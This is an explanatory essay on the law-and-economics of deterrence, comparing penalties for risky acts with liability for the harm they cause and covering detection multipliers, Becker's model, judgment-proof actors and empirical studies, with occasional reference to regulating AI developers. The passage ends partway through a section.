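# Punishing risky acts or the harm they cause: the economics of deterrence and its use for AI developers

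## What it means to punish the act or the harm

The economics of deterrence studies how legal penalties change what people and firms do, and what should trigger those penalties. A city can fine a hotel owner for operating without sprinklers, whether or not the building ever burns. Alternatively, a court can make the owner pay damages only if a fire injures guests. Either threat gives the owner a reason to install sprinklers. Drivers face both kinds of penalty, a ticket for speeding and a lawsuit if they crash and injure someone. Lawmakers face the same choice with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies' risky decisions rarely cause observable harm.

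An act-based sanction is a penalty for a risky act, whether or not harm follows. A harm-based sanction is a penalty, or an award of damages, that the actor pays only if the act causes harm. The difference matters because dangerous acts usually cause no harm. If leaving sprinklers out of a building always led to a fire, both sanctions would always apply together and the distinction would be irrelevant (Obidzinski 2016, *Act-Based Sanctions*). When harm depends on chance, economists use expected harm, which is the probability q that the act causes harm multiplied by the size h of that harm. A 1% chance of a fire that would do 5 million in damage is an expected harm of 50,000.

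### Three moments for intervention

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguished three stages at which the state can intervene. Before the act, officials can prevent it, for instance by fencing in a reservoir to keep people from polluting it or by refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate. After the act, they can punish it whether or not it causes harm, as when someone shoots at a person and misses. After the harm, a court can make the injurer pay for it.

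Tort law, under which victims sue the people who injured them, applies only at the last of the three moments. Safety regulation applies at the first two, and criminal law applies at all three.

| Branch of law | Before the act | After the act | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | | | Damages for a car accident |
| Safety regulation | A restaurant cannot open until it passes inspection | A fine for failing to mark the exits | |
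| Criminal law | A police officer takes away a gun | Punishment for attempted murder | Heavier punishment for murder |

These places depend on what counts as "the act". Shavell assumed a person who makes a single choice, such as whether to fire a gun, but acknowledged that real conduct comes in stages. Someone may brandish the gun before firing it, and arresting them at that point both punishes the brandishing and can prevent the shooting.

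### How economists came to the question

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell trace the economics of law enforcement to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. After Bentham, economists largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker formalized the enforcement problem in 1968. Donald Wittman addressed the timing of intervention in his 1977 article *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability*, whose subtitle presents it as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For example, an inspector who checks a truck's brakes monitors an input to road safety, while a court that hears a case after a crash examines the output.

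Shavell followed with two 1983 papers that were published in journals in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) modeled the first three mathematically. In the model, the regulator cannot tell firms' risks apart, so it sets a single standard of care that is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm match its care to its own risk, but the incentive to take care weakens if the firm has few assets or a fair chance of never being sued. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad,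 Johnson and Ulen 1987) soon examined whether the two methods were substitutes or complements.

This early work did not quite compare act-based with harm-based sanctions. In Shavell's model, a firm must meet the standard before it may operate, which is prevention under his later classification, while liability is imposed through a private lawsuit. The two policies therefore differ in timing, form of intervention and enforcer all at once. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) separated these differences by classifying methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention and who intervenes. *The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski, 2006; journal version 2011) then made the cleanest comparison, between act-based and harm-based sanctions within public enforcement alone.

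### The test economists apply

Shavell compares triggers by the total benefit people get from their acts, minus the harm the acts do and the cost of enforcement. Enforcement means identifying the right people, applying the law to them and carrying out the sanction. For a single act with benefit b, the total is b minus qh minus the cost of enforcement.

On this test, some harmful acts should go ahead. A delivery firm should keep driving if its trips are worth more than the harm from the accidents they cause. A penalty heavy enough to stop it produces overdeterrence, which means blocking acts whose benefit exceeds their expected harm or making people take excessive precautions. A fine itself costs society nothing, because the treasury gains what the offender loses. Prison makes society worse off, because the state pays for the cell and nobody gains from the prisoner's suffering.

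Polinsky and Shavell note that some writers, including George Stigler, have questioned whether the first term of the sum, the offender's gain, should count as a benefit to society. Leaving it out would justify stronger deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The objection is persuasive for theft or assault but much weaker for a hotel or a chemical store, where the gain is the ordinary value of a lawful business. The test also gives no weight to compensation in its own right. Shavell sets it aside because people can insure themselves against losses, and he leaves the distribution of income to taxes and welfare payments. The test therefore rates damages paid to a victim and a fine paid to the treasury equally if they deter equally.

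### One act, two penalties

Shavell illustrates the choice with an act that is worth 50 to the actor (b) and has a 10% chance (q) of causing harm of 1,000 (h). The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society loses 50 on average each time someone commits the act.

Suppose the authority always detects the act and fines the actor 100 for it. The actor would gain 50 and lose 100, so the actor refrains. Now suppose the authority ignores the act but makes the actor pay 1,000 if harm occurs. The actor would gain 50 and face a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which is an average loss of 100, so the two penalties deter equally. Polinsky and Shavell give a similar example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. A $10 million penalty for the spill and a $1 million penalty for using the tank give its owner the same incentive.

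A fine of 60 would also have stopped the actor who gains 50. The reason to set it at 100, the expected harm, is that the authority usually cannot see how much a particular person gains from the act. At that level, people who gain more than 100 commit the act and pay the fine, and the rest do not commit it. *The structure of fines in the light of political competition* (Langlais and Obidzinski, 2014) derives the general result for benefits spread evenly across a population between zero and some maximum. Suppose 1,000 people could each commit the act once, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 200.

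| Rule | People who go ahead | People who pay | Each pays | Benefits minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ban that nobody breaks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 100 for the act | 500 | 500 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Payment of 1,000 for the harm | 500 | about 50 | 1,000 | about 25,000 |

With no penalty, the acts produce benefits of 100,000 and expected harm of 100,000, so the net benefit is zero. The complete ban prevents all the harm but also eliminates all the benefit. Under either sanction, only the 500 acts worth more than 100 still take place, and they bring in 75,000 and cause about 50,000 of harm. Offenders also pay about the same total under either sanction, 50,000.

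The two rules still differ in who pays. Garoupa and Obidzinski found that act-based sanctions punish more people, each more lightly. Here, the fine falls on all 500 people who took the risk, including about 450 who hurt nobody. The payment for harm falls only on the 50 who were unlucky, and each pays ten times as much. The two outcomes rank equally on the welfare test as long as collecting a penalty costs nothing. If a penalty deters everyone, nobody pays under either rule, so this difference disappears.

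### Strict liability and negligence

A harm-based sanction may or may not depend on fault. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the required standard. Polinsky and Shavell explain that strict liability is easier to apply because a court needs to establish only the harm. To judge negligence, the court must also work out what the injurer should have done, which requires knowing what the safer course would have cost.

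Both rules can produce the right amount of care. Suppose that a precaution costing 30 would cut the chance of harm in the running example from 10% to 5%, and so reduce the expected harm from 100 to 50. The precaution is worth taking because it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A strictly liable actor takes it because 30 for the precaution plus 50 in expected payments is less than the 100 in expected payments without it. An actor under a negligence rule that requires the precaution also takes it, because spending 30 removes any liability.

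Strict liability and negligence can lead to different decisions about whether to act at all. Even with the precaution, the act costs society 80 and yields the actor only 50. Under strict liability, the actor bears the full 80 and doesn't go ahead. Under negligence, the actor bears only the 30 spent on the precaution, so he gains 20 by going ahead and leaves others to bear an expected harm of 50. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the general point with a car owner who complies with emissions rules and therefore has no reason to drive less, although every mile still pollutes.

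Many safety regulations leave the same gap. They penalise the breach of a standard but charge nothing for the risk that remains after compliance. Under the sprinkler fine, for example, a hotel owner who has installed the sprinklers owes nothing more, whatever danger is left. The equality between 100 for the act and 1,000 for the harm therefore assumes that the charge for the act equals its whole expected harm and that liability for the harm is strict.

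### What the equivalence assumes

Even for that pair, the tie depends on conditions that real cases often don't meet. Langlais and Obidzinski build several of these conditions into their model, and Obidzinski lists other ways the tie fails.

- The authority is as likely to find and penalise the act as it is to find and penalise the author of the harm. Writing these chances as d(act) and d(harm), both equal 1 in the example. If both fell to one half, the two penalties would still deter equally, but only half as strongly as before, and doubling each of them would make up the loss.
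- The actor can pay. An owner whose assets, y, come to 300 can hand over 100 for the act but not 1,000 for the harm. Economists call someone who cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause judgment-proof.
- The actor is risk neutral, which means that a certain loss of 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 weigh the same. Many people would pay something to avoid the second.
- The authority can estimate the expected harm, and the actor sees the risk as the authority does. An actor who puts the chance of harm at 2% treats a payment of 1,000 as an expected cost of only 20. In Langlais and Obidzinski's model the authority can correct for this by raising the payment, here to 5,000, but it has to know what the actor believes.
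- Imposing a penalty costs nothing, and the authority makes no mistakes about who should pay. Otherwise it matters that one rule penalises 500 people and the other 50.
- Once committed to the act, the actor can do nothing more to make harm less likely. If such steps exist, a flat fine for the act gives no reason to take them, whereas a payment for harm does.

The analysis also assumes that the authority chooses whatever scores best on the welfare test. When Langlais and Obidzinski replaced that authority with two candidates competing for votes, the indifference between the rules disappeared. Both candidates offered harm-based sanctions when citizens thought harm more likely than the government did, and act-based sanctions when citizens thought it less likely. In each case voters got the trigger that deterred more, with a fine that could be higher or lower than the one the welfare test recommends.

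## Setting the size of the penalty when detection is uncertain

Authorities miss much of the conduct they want to penalise. An inspector may never visit a given hotel, and a firm that leaks solvent into a river may leave no trace linking it to the dead fish. An actor who expects to get away with something three times out of four will treat a fine of 100 as a cost of 25. The authority can restore the incentive to comply by catching more offenders or by raising the fine.

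### The probability multiplier

Suppose an act is certain to cause harm h, and the authority catches a share d of the people who commit it and fines each person caught F. A risk-neutral actor goes ahead if the gain b exceeds the average fine, d × F. Society is better off with the act only if b exceeds h. These two conditions match when d × F = h, or F = h/d. Economists call 1/d the probability multiplier.

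Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of an act that causes $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected. The right fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, or $4,000. An offender then pays $1,000 on average, and so commits the act only if it is worth more to them than the harm it does. Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham with essentially noting this formula by 1789.

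When harm depends on chance, the penalty has to make the average payment equal the expected harm, qh. The formula then takes a different form for each trigger:

- Act-based sanction: d(act) × F = qh, so F = qh / d(act).
- Harm-based sanction: q × d(harm) × F = qh, so F = h / d(harm).

The chance of harm, q, drops out of the second formula because it appears on both sides. In the running example, an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the detection rate is 25% for both triggers, the penalty is 400 for the act or 4,000 for the harm, and either one costs the actor 100 on average.

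The two detection rates can differ widely. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the police may easily find a driver who has caused a crash but not one who only speeds, while an inspector may find a badly maintained oil tank more easily than a leak at sea. The table applies invented detection rates to the same act.

| Case | d(act) | d(harm) | Penalty for the act | Penalty for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
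| Everyone is caught | 100% | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Equal detection | 25% | 25% | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hidden act, conspicuous harm | 2% | 80% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Visible act, untraceable harm | 50% | 5% | 200 | 20,000 |

Economists usually say that act-based penalties can be smaller, which is true when the act and the harm are equally likely to be detected. But the penalty for the act must be larger whenever d(act) is lower than q × d(harm), as in the third case, where the figures are 2% and 8%. An authority that rarely detects the act therefore loses the main advantage of penalising it, which is that the actor can more easily afford the penalty.

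### Counting the rarity of harm twice

The multiplier for a harm-based penalty should depend only on the chance that the authority finds the actor once harm has occurred. If that chance is 25%, the multiplier is 4, and the penalty for causing harm of 1,000 should be 4,000. It is easy to make the mistake of also counting the chance that harm occurs. If that chance is 10%, the actor pays only 2.5% of the time, which would give a multiplier of 40 and a penalty of 40,000.

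That penalty is ten times too high, because the actor would pay 1,000 on average for an act whose expected harm is 100. None of the 1,000 people in the earlier example would commit the act, so society would lose the net benefit of 25,000.

The multiplier should make up only for harm that happens and goes unpenalised. In 90% of cases the actor pays nothing because there is no harm, so these cases are not escapes. Multiplying the actual harm of 1,000 by 4 or the expected harm of 100 by 40 gives the correct penalty of 4,000. Multiplying the actual harm by 40 mixes the two methods and gives 40,000, which is ten times too high.

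Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, give a general principle that avoids the error. Each cost to society should be divided by the chance, at the moment society incurs it, that the injurer will have to pay. When a tank ruptures, that chance is d(harm), however unlikely the rupture was beforehand. In their example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the authority catches half of all polluters, and imposing a fine costs the state $3,000. Dividing the harm by one half gives $20,000, and the state's $3,000 is added without adjustment because the polluter is certain to pay by the time the state spends it, so the fine is $23,000.

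A very large multiple can have other justifications. Proposals to add punitive damages to AI near misses, for example, rely on the possibility of much larger harms that no developer could pay for.

### Becker's model and the case for very high fines

The formula h/d takes the detection rate as given. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 essay) examines how much detection a society should pay for. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motives. The number of offences falls when the chance of conviction or the punishment rises, and it also depends on other factors, such as the income people can earn legally.

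Society's loss in the model has three parts. The first is the net damage from offences, which is the harm to others minus the offenders' gains. The second is the cost of police and courts, which rises with the chance of conviction. The third is the loss from punishment, which is large for prison and roughly zero for fines. The authority chooses the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment that minimise the total loss.

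This implies that more damaging offences generally deserve both more detection and heavier punishment. Bentham had advised making punishments more severe where they were less certain. Becker thought that was correct if the chance of conviction was fixed, but often wrong if the authority could choose both that chance and the severity of the punishment. American figures for 1960 fit his view. About 58% of known murders ended in a finding of guilt, compared with 13% of burglaries, and state prisoners served an average of 121 months for murder and 25 for burglary.

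Becker's best-known conclusion from the model is that, when offenders are risk neutral, the loss is smallest if the chance of conviction is "arbitrarily close to zero" and the punishment is correspondingly high. Risk-neutral offenders care only about the average penalty, so the authority can cut the chance of conviction and raise the penalty in proportion without changing the number of offences. Each time it does this, it saves money on police and courts.

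In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both cost the offender $1,000 on average, but the second requires much less enforcement. A $100,000 fine would need only a 1% chance of detection. Raising the fine can keep reducing enforcement costs until the fine equals everything the offender owns.

Even then, the authority should accept some underdeterrence by spending slightly less on detection than it would take to make the average fine equal the harm. If the average fine did equal the harm, the people it only just deterred would have gains almost as large as the harm they would cause, so society would lose very little if they went ahead. Cutting detection slightly would therefore save money and add almost no net harm.

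Becker did not recommend near-zero enforcement in practice. Polinsky and Shavell note that he suggested the maximal-fine result, although much of his analysis implicitly assumes a lower fine, and that economists first stated the result explicitly in 1979. Becker cited early studies of seven American felonies in which offences responded more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. In his model, that pattern means offenders like risk. A small chance of a huge penalty deters such people less than a larger chance of a moderate one, so the best policy uses a positive chance of conviction and a finite punishment. He also suggested that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England had severe but rarely imposed punishments because more police, judges and juries visibly cost money, while harsher sentences for the few offenders convicted seemed a cheap substitute.

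### Why penalties should stay below the maximum

The simplest limit is wealth. An actor with assets y cannot pay more than y, so if the harm is h, no fine can fully compensate for a detection probability below h/y. Unequal wealth lowers the best fine further. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most. One reason is that the authority needs a fairly high detection rate to deter people who cannot pay much. At that rate, a fine equal to a rich person's entire wealth would be far more than the harm justifies.

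Risk aversion is another reason to limit the size of penalties. Some people will still commit the act, and Polinsky and Shavell (1979) counted their fear of a severe penalty as a loss to society, because their welfare matters too. Becker had instead concluded that risk aversion strengthens the case for rare and severe penalties, because in his model a small chance of ruin deters risk-averse offenders more than a certain penalty of the same average size.

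For example, suppose that a 25% chance of a $4,000 fine feels as bad to an actor as losing $1,200 for sure, and that an 8% chance of a $10,000 fine feels just as bad. The two policies deter equally. Under the first, the treasury collects $1,000 on average from each offender, so $200 of the burden benefits nobody. Under the second, it collects $800, so $400 of the burden benefits nobody. Switching from the first policy to the second is worthwhile only if it saves more than $200 per offender in enforcement costs.

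This objection is weaker when the penalty depends on fault. If everyone meets the required standard and the authority makes no mistakes, nobody pays the fine or bears any risk from it.

Another limit is that the same patrol may catch several kinds of offence, such as littering, speeding and driving through a red light. If the police cut patrols because a ruinous fine would deter litterers anyway, they also catch fewer dangerous drivers, whose fines may already be as high as they can pay. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when one detection rate covers many offences, the fine should equal the harm divided by the detection rate (h/d) and reach the maximum only for the most harmful offences. With a 10% detection rate, the fine would be 500 for an act that does 50 of harm and 20,000 for one that does 2,000.

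Fines that rise with harm also give offenders a reason to choose the less harmful of two acts. Economists call this marginal deterrence, a term that apparently comes from George Stigler, although Beccaria and Bentham had already made the point. If kidnapping carries the maximum penalty, a kidnapper faces no further punishment for killing the victim. Similarly, a firm that would lose all its assets for dumping one gallon of waste faces no larger penalty for dumping five. Polinsky and Shavell show that the multiplier solves this problem automatically when the offender can pay. If each gallon does $100 of harm, the average fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, so the polluter pays, on average, for the harm each extra gallon does.

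Marginal deterrence can conflict with deterring people from offending at all. If the worst act already carries the highest possible penalty, the authority can widen the gap between penalties only by lowering the penalty for lesser acts, and more people may then commit those acts. The authority can sometimes avoid this problem by varying detection, for instance by assigning more police to kidnappings in which the victim dies.

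Finally, raising the penalty may lower the chance that offenders are punished. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Suppose an authority replaces a $4,000 fine imposed for 25% of offenses with a $20,000 fine imposed for 5%, expecting the average fine per offense to remain $1,000. If courts then convict half as often as expected, the average drops to $500 and the harsher law deters less. Polinsky and Shavell add that people try harder to avoid detection as fines rise, and may hide assets to avoid paying. They found that this could make the best fine higher or lower. Less detection saves the state the cost of imposing fines, but deterrence falls if detection drops by a larger proportion than the fine rises.

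### Making the actor weigh the harm or removing the gain

If an act causes harm h and is detected with probability d, a fine of h/d deters the actor unless the gain b is larger than the harm. A different approach is to set the fine high enough that the actor always expects to lose by acting. Becker quotes Bentham's rule that the evil of a punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence, and any fine above b/d satisfies it.

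In the running example, an act-based fine at 25% detection must exceed 200 to remove a gain of 50, while the fine that reflects the expected harm is 400. Both stop that actor, but the two approaches have different effects on someone who would gain 150 from the same act. At 400, this person pays 100 on average and goes ahead, which is the right outcome because the gain exceeds the expected harm of 100. Removing the gain would take a fine above 600, and stopping the act would cost society the difference of 50.

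To remove the gain, the authority must also know how large it is. If it assumes a gain of 50 and charges slightly more than 200, someone who gains 90 will go ahead, even though the expected harm is 100.

Removing the offender's gain makes sense when the harm always exceeds it. Becker shows that in that case, if enforcement were free, the authority should set penalties high enough to stop every offence. It can overestimate the gain without deterring any worthwhile acts.

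It also makes sense where the law prescribes a precaution that is clearly worth taking. Polinsky and Shavell consider a $700 precaution that would prevent $1,000 of harm. If a firm that omits it is caught 25% of the time, a $4,000 fine is enough to make the firm take the precaution, but so is any fine above $2,800. A much larger fine does not stop useful activity, because the firm can avoid it by spending the $700. But if the authority makes mistakes, a large fine may lead firms to spend too much on precautions to protect themselves.

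Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?*, restates his 1981 argument that "punishment equal to damage done" and "enough punishment to deter" are each right under different conditions. The choice between them depends partly on enforcement costs. Stopping the theft of a television worth $500 to its owner and $400 to the thief saves society $100. If stopping it takes another $200 of spending on police, courts and prisons, society is better off allowing the theft. The average penalty should therefore equal the harm minus the cost of deterring one more offence.

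That cost can be negative, because deterring an offence saves the expense of investigating and punishing it. In Friedman's example, each offence does $1,000 of harm and costs the state half of the average penalty to enforce. An average penalty of $1,000 leaves 100 offences a year, which cost $50,000 to enforce. Raising the penalty to $1,100 cuts the number to 50 and the enforcement cost to $27,500. The 50 deterred offenders would each have gained about $1,050, which is $50 more than the harm, so society loses about $2,500 by deterring them. It saves $22,500 on enforcement and ends up about $20,000 better off.

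The best penalty thus depends on how people respond. If a higher penalty would stop only a few of them, it mostly adds to the cost of punishing the rest, and the average penalty should be less than the harm. If a small increase would stop nearly everyone, the average penalty should be high enough to do so, even if it exceeds the harm. When enforcement is cheap, the average penalty should about equal the harm. Friedman thinks this simple rule describes the law's aim fairly well for speeding, pollution and overdue library books. It is misleading for murder, where it seems to imply that the law avoids harsher sentences because they would prevent too many murders. He explains that sentences are not harsher because preventing more murders would cost more than people are willing to pay.

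### Evidence on certainty and severity

Most of the evidence suggests that raising the chance of a penalty deters more than raising its size, although the theory predicts that doubling either has the same effect on risk-neutral offenders. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of economic research that concentrated on the previous twenty years, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from a large literature on rule-breaking, and identified the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important factor. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, which draws on an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, also concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment. Nagin stressed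 that results vary widely, from no effect to apparently very large ones.

These findings count against trading detection for severity. If people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the fine, replacing a $4,000 fine and a 25% chance of detection with a $10,000 fine and a 10% chance weakens deterrence, even though the average fine is the same. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) raises the possibility that severity has only a nominal effect when the chance of getting caught is low. If so, the multiplier is least effective at low detection rates, where the formula makes it largest.

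It is less clear how far this pattern carries over to fines on firms. Becker attributed the pattern to offenders' taste for risk. Polinsky and Shavell offer an explanation specific to prison. The first years may be the worst and people discount the later ones, so doubling a sentence would less than double its deterrent effect. A fine payable today does not have that problem, since $2,000 is twice $1,000.

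Drunk driving provides better evidence on the severity of act-based sanctions, because the law punishes drivers for their blood alcohol whether or not they crash. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, used records of 512,964 tests in Washington State. A reading of 0.08 there makes a driver guilty of driving under the influence, and a reading above 0.15 brings heavier penalties. Drivers cannot control their reading to the third decimal place, so those just below a threshold should resemble those just above it in everything but the punishment. Hansen found no bunching of readings on either side of the thresholds, and no significant differences in drivers' age, sex, race or previous tests.

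He then counted how many drivers the police tested again, or who refused a test, within four years.

| Threshold | Change in fines and jail time | Repeat rate just below | Fall in repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Fines up 32%, jail time up 44% | 10.3% | About 2 percentage points (17%) |
| 0.15 | Fines up 9%, jail time up 8% | 12.5% | About 1 percentage point (9%) |

Heavier punishment reduced repeat offending in this case. It isn't possible to say how much of the fall came from fines, because other penalties changed at the same blood-alcohol thresholds. First offenders lose their licence for 90 days above 0.08 and for a year above 0.15.

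Hansen concluded that deterrence was the main cause of the fall in repeat offending, though he did not completely rule out other explanations. Losing a licence could also reduce drunk driving by keeping people off the road, but the fall at the 0.08 blood-alcohol threshold was largest between 91 and 365 days after the test, when most suspensions had ended. Rehabilitation could also have contributed, but repeat offending fell at the 0.15 threshold even though court-ordered alcohol treatment hardly changed there.

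The study is a narrow test of Becker's theory, because everyone in it had already encountered the police. It shows how punishment affects people who have experienced it, but gives little evidence about drivers who have only heard of the penalty. The result at 0.15 is also slightly hard to reconcile with the theory. Washington's penalties for a second offence don't depend on whether the first reading was above or below 0.15, so drivers on both sides faced the same future penalties. In Becker's model, their past punishment should matter only if it changed what they expected. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) found a similar effect in Germany, where a one-month licence suspension for repeated speeding reduced the chance of reoffending within a year by 20%. Gehrsitz also attributed most of the effect to the experience of the punishment.

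Hansen's results are also relevant to marginal deterrence. In the working-paper version, Hansen argued that lowering the blood-alcohol limit to 0.05 would save relatively few lives. He expected penalties that rise steadily with blood alcohol to save more, because they would better deter the drivers most likely to be in fatal crashes.

For firms, the best evidence here concerns inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that safety officials had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that they had not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% fall in injury rates (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and a 26% fall in the cost of injuries (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were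 more likely to close.

The study was a less clean experiment than its title suggests. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the pool for random selection, so they built the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, and the department rated the causal evidence as moderate.

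Besides raising the expected penalty, an inspection may show a manager a hazard that nobody had noticed, and the firm might then fix it even without the threat of a fine. The study therefore supports sending inspectors, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit comes from deterrence. It also doesn't compare more inspections with higher fines, and an authority would need that comparison before cutting its inspectors and relying on a larger multiplier.

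## Checking whether the offender could pay

A penalty deters only up to the value of the offender's assets, because nobody can lose more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will treat the $100,000 judgment the same as one for $30,000, and so will take too little care.

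Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for, though some lawyers use the term only for people who own nothing at all. He described an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. The utility might build the plant even though the risk outweighs the savings, and might then spend too little on running it safely. Even a very rich company, including an AI developer, is judgment-proof in this sense if it could cause a large enough disaster.

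### How care depends on assets

In Shavell's model, the more an actor spends on care, x, the lower the chance of harm, q(x). Society is best off when the actor minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + q(x)h, where h is the size of the harm. Under strict liability, an actor whose assets y are less than h minimises x + q(x)y. If h is 1,000, a precaution that cuts the chance of harm by one percentage point is worth 10 to society but only 3 to an actor with assets of 300.

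In Shavell's first proposition, actors with very few assets take no care under strict liability. Above some level of assets they start to take care, and they take more as their assets rise. Under negligence, actors with few assets ignore the required standard and behave as they would under strict liability. Once their assets pass a threshold, which is always lower than the harm, they jump to the full standard. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives an equation for the threshold. If x* is the required care, x(y) is the care that an actor with assets y would take under strict liability, and q is the probability of an accident given the care taken, the actor switches to the full standard when x* = x(y) + q(x(y))y.

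The precaution in the running example costs 30 and cuts the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 10% to 5%. Suppose an actor gains so much from the act that they will go ahead regardless. Under strict liability, the precaution saves them 5% of their assets on average, so they take it only if they have more than 600. Under negligence, it frees them from liability, which saves them 10% of their assets on average, so they take it if they have more than 300. An actor with between 300 and 600 therefore takes the precaution only under negligence, and one with less than 300 takes it under neither rule.

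This advantage concerns care only, because negligence still leaves careful actors free to commit acts that do more harm than good. If the act is worth only 50 to the actor, as in the original example, the better rule depends on the actor's assets:

| Assets | Under strict liability | Society's net loss | Under negligence | Society's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Acts without the precaution | 50 | Acts without the precaution | 50 |
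| 400 | Acts without the precaution | 50 | Acts with the precaution | 30 |
| 700 | Does not act | 0 | Acts with the precaution | 30 |

Shavell treated care as effort, such as paying attention while driving, which leaves the actor's assets intact. Miceli and Segerson explain that Beard (1990) reached a different result for care that costs money. Victims can't collect money already spent on care, so an actor who expects an accident to bankrupt them gets some care at a discount and may even take too much. Suppose a precaution costs 52 and reduces the expected harm by only 50. Without it, an actor with exactly 1,000 has a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 100. With it, they spend 52 and have a 5% chance of losing the remaining 948, a total expected loss of 99.40, so they buy it. The discount equals the chance of harm, so it hardly matters when harm is unlikely.

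A lack of assets also makes a lawsuit less likely. Miceli and Segerson added legal costs to the model and found that victims do not sue if the actor, after paying its own legal costs, would have too little left to cover theirs. If a trial would cost each side 100, nobody sues an actor with less than 200, so that actor takes no care. Low assets therefore weaken a harm-based sanction both by capping what the actor can pay and by lowering d(harm), the chance that it has to pay anything.

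### Why a penalty for the act reaches further

The main economic argument for act-based sanctions is that they can deter people who could never pay for the harm. In the running example, the actor gains 50 from the act. Shavell calculated that the threat of paying for the harm deters them only if they have assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 costs them 50 on average. A certain fine of 100 for the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50, even if they can't pay the whole fine, because losing 50 cancels their gain.

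The general condition allows for imperfect detection. The most that an authority can take from an actor is y, so the largest expected penalty under each trigger is:

- Act-based sanction: d(act) × y
- Harm-based sanction: q × d(harm) × y

The act-based threat is larger whenever d(act) exceeds q × d(harm). Assets cancel out of the comparison, so this holds for rich and poor actors alike. The difference matters only when an actor couldn't pay one of the penalties in full, because an actor who could pay either faces the same expected cost under both.

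An act-based sanction deters an actor with gain b only if y is at least b/d(act). A harm-based sanction does so only if y is at least b/(q × d(harm)). The next table applies these formulas to a gain of 50, assuming that the authority penalises 80% of those who cause harm. The expected harm is 100 in every row, but the harm itself becomes rarer and larger from row to row.

| Chance of harm (q) | Size of harm (h) | Assets needed: penalty for harm | Assets needed: penalty for the act, always detected | Assets needed: penalty for the act, 2% detected |
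|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 625 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,250 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 62,500 | 50 | 2,500 |

When the authority always detects the act, the act-based sanction requires less than a tenth of the assets that the harm-based sanction does in the first row, and less than a thousandth in the last. With 2% detection, it requires more assets than the harm-based sanction in the first row but fewer in the other two. The two sanctions require the same assets when the chance of harm is 2.5%. Even a weak inspection system can therefore deter more people than liability does if the harm is rare enough. But if the authority caught only one act in 2,000, the act-based sanction would require assets of 100,000, more than the harm-based sanction requires in any row.

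Act-based sanctions don't solve the problem for everyone. Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example, whose gains from the act are spread evenly between 0 and 200, all have the same assets. The authority catches every offender and charges either 100 for the act or 1,000 for the harm.

| Assets of each person | People who go ahead: penalty for harm | Benefits minus harm | People who go ahead: penalty for the act | Benefits minus harm |
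|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 25,000 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 300 | 850 | 12,750 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 50 | 975 | about 2,400 | 750 | 18,750 |

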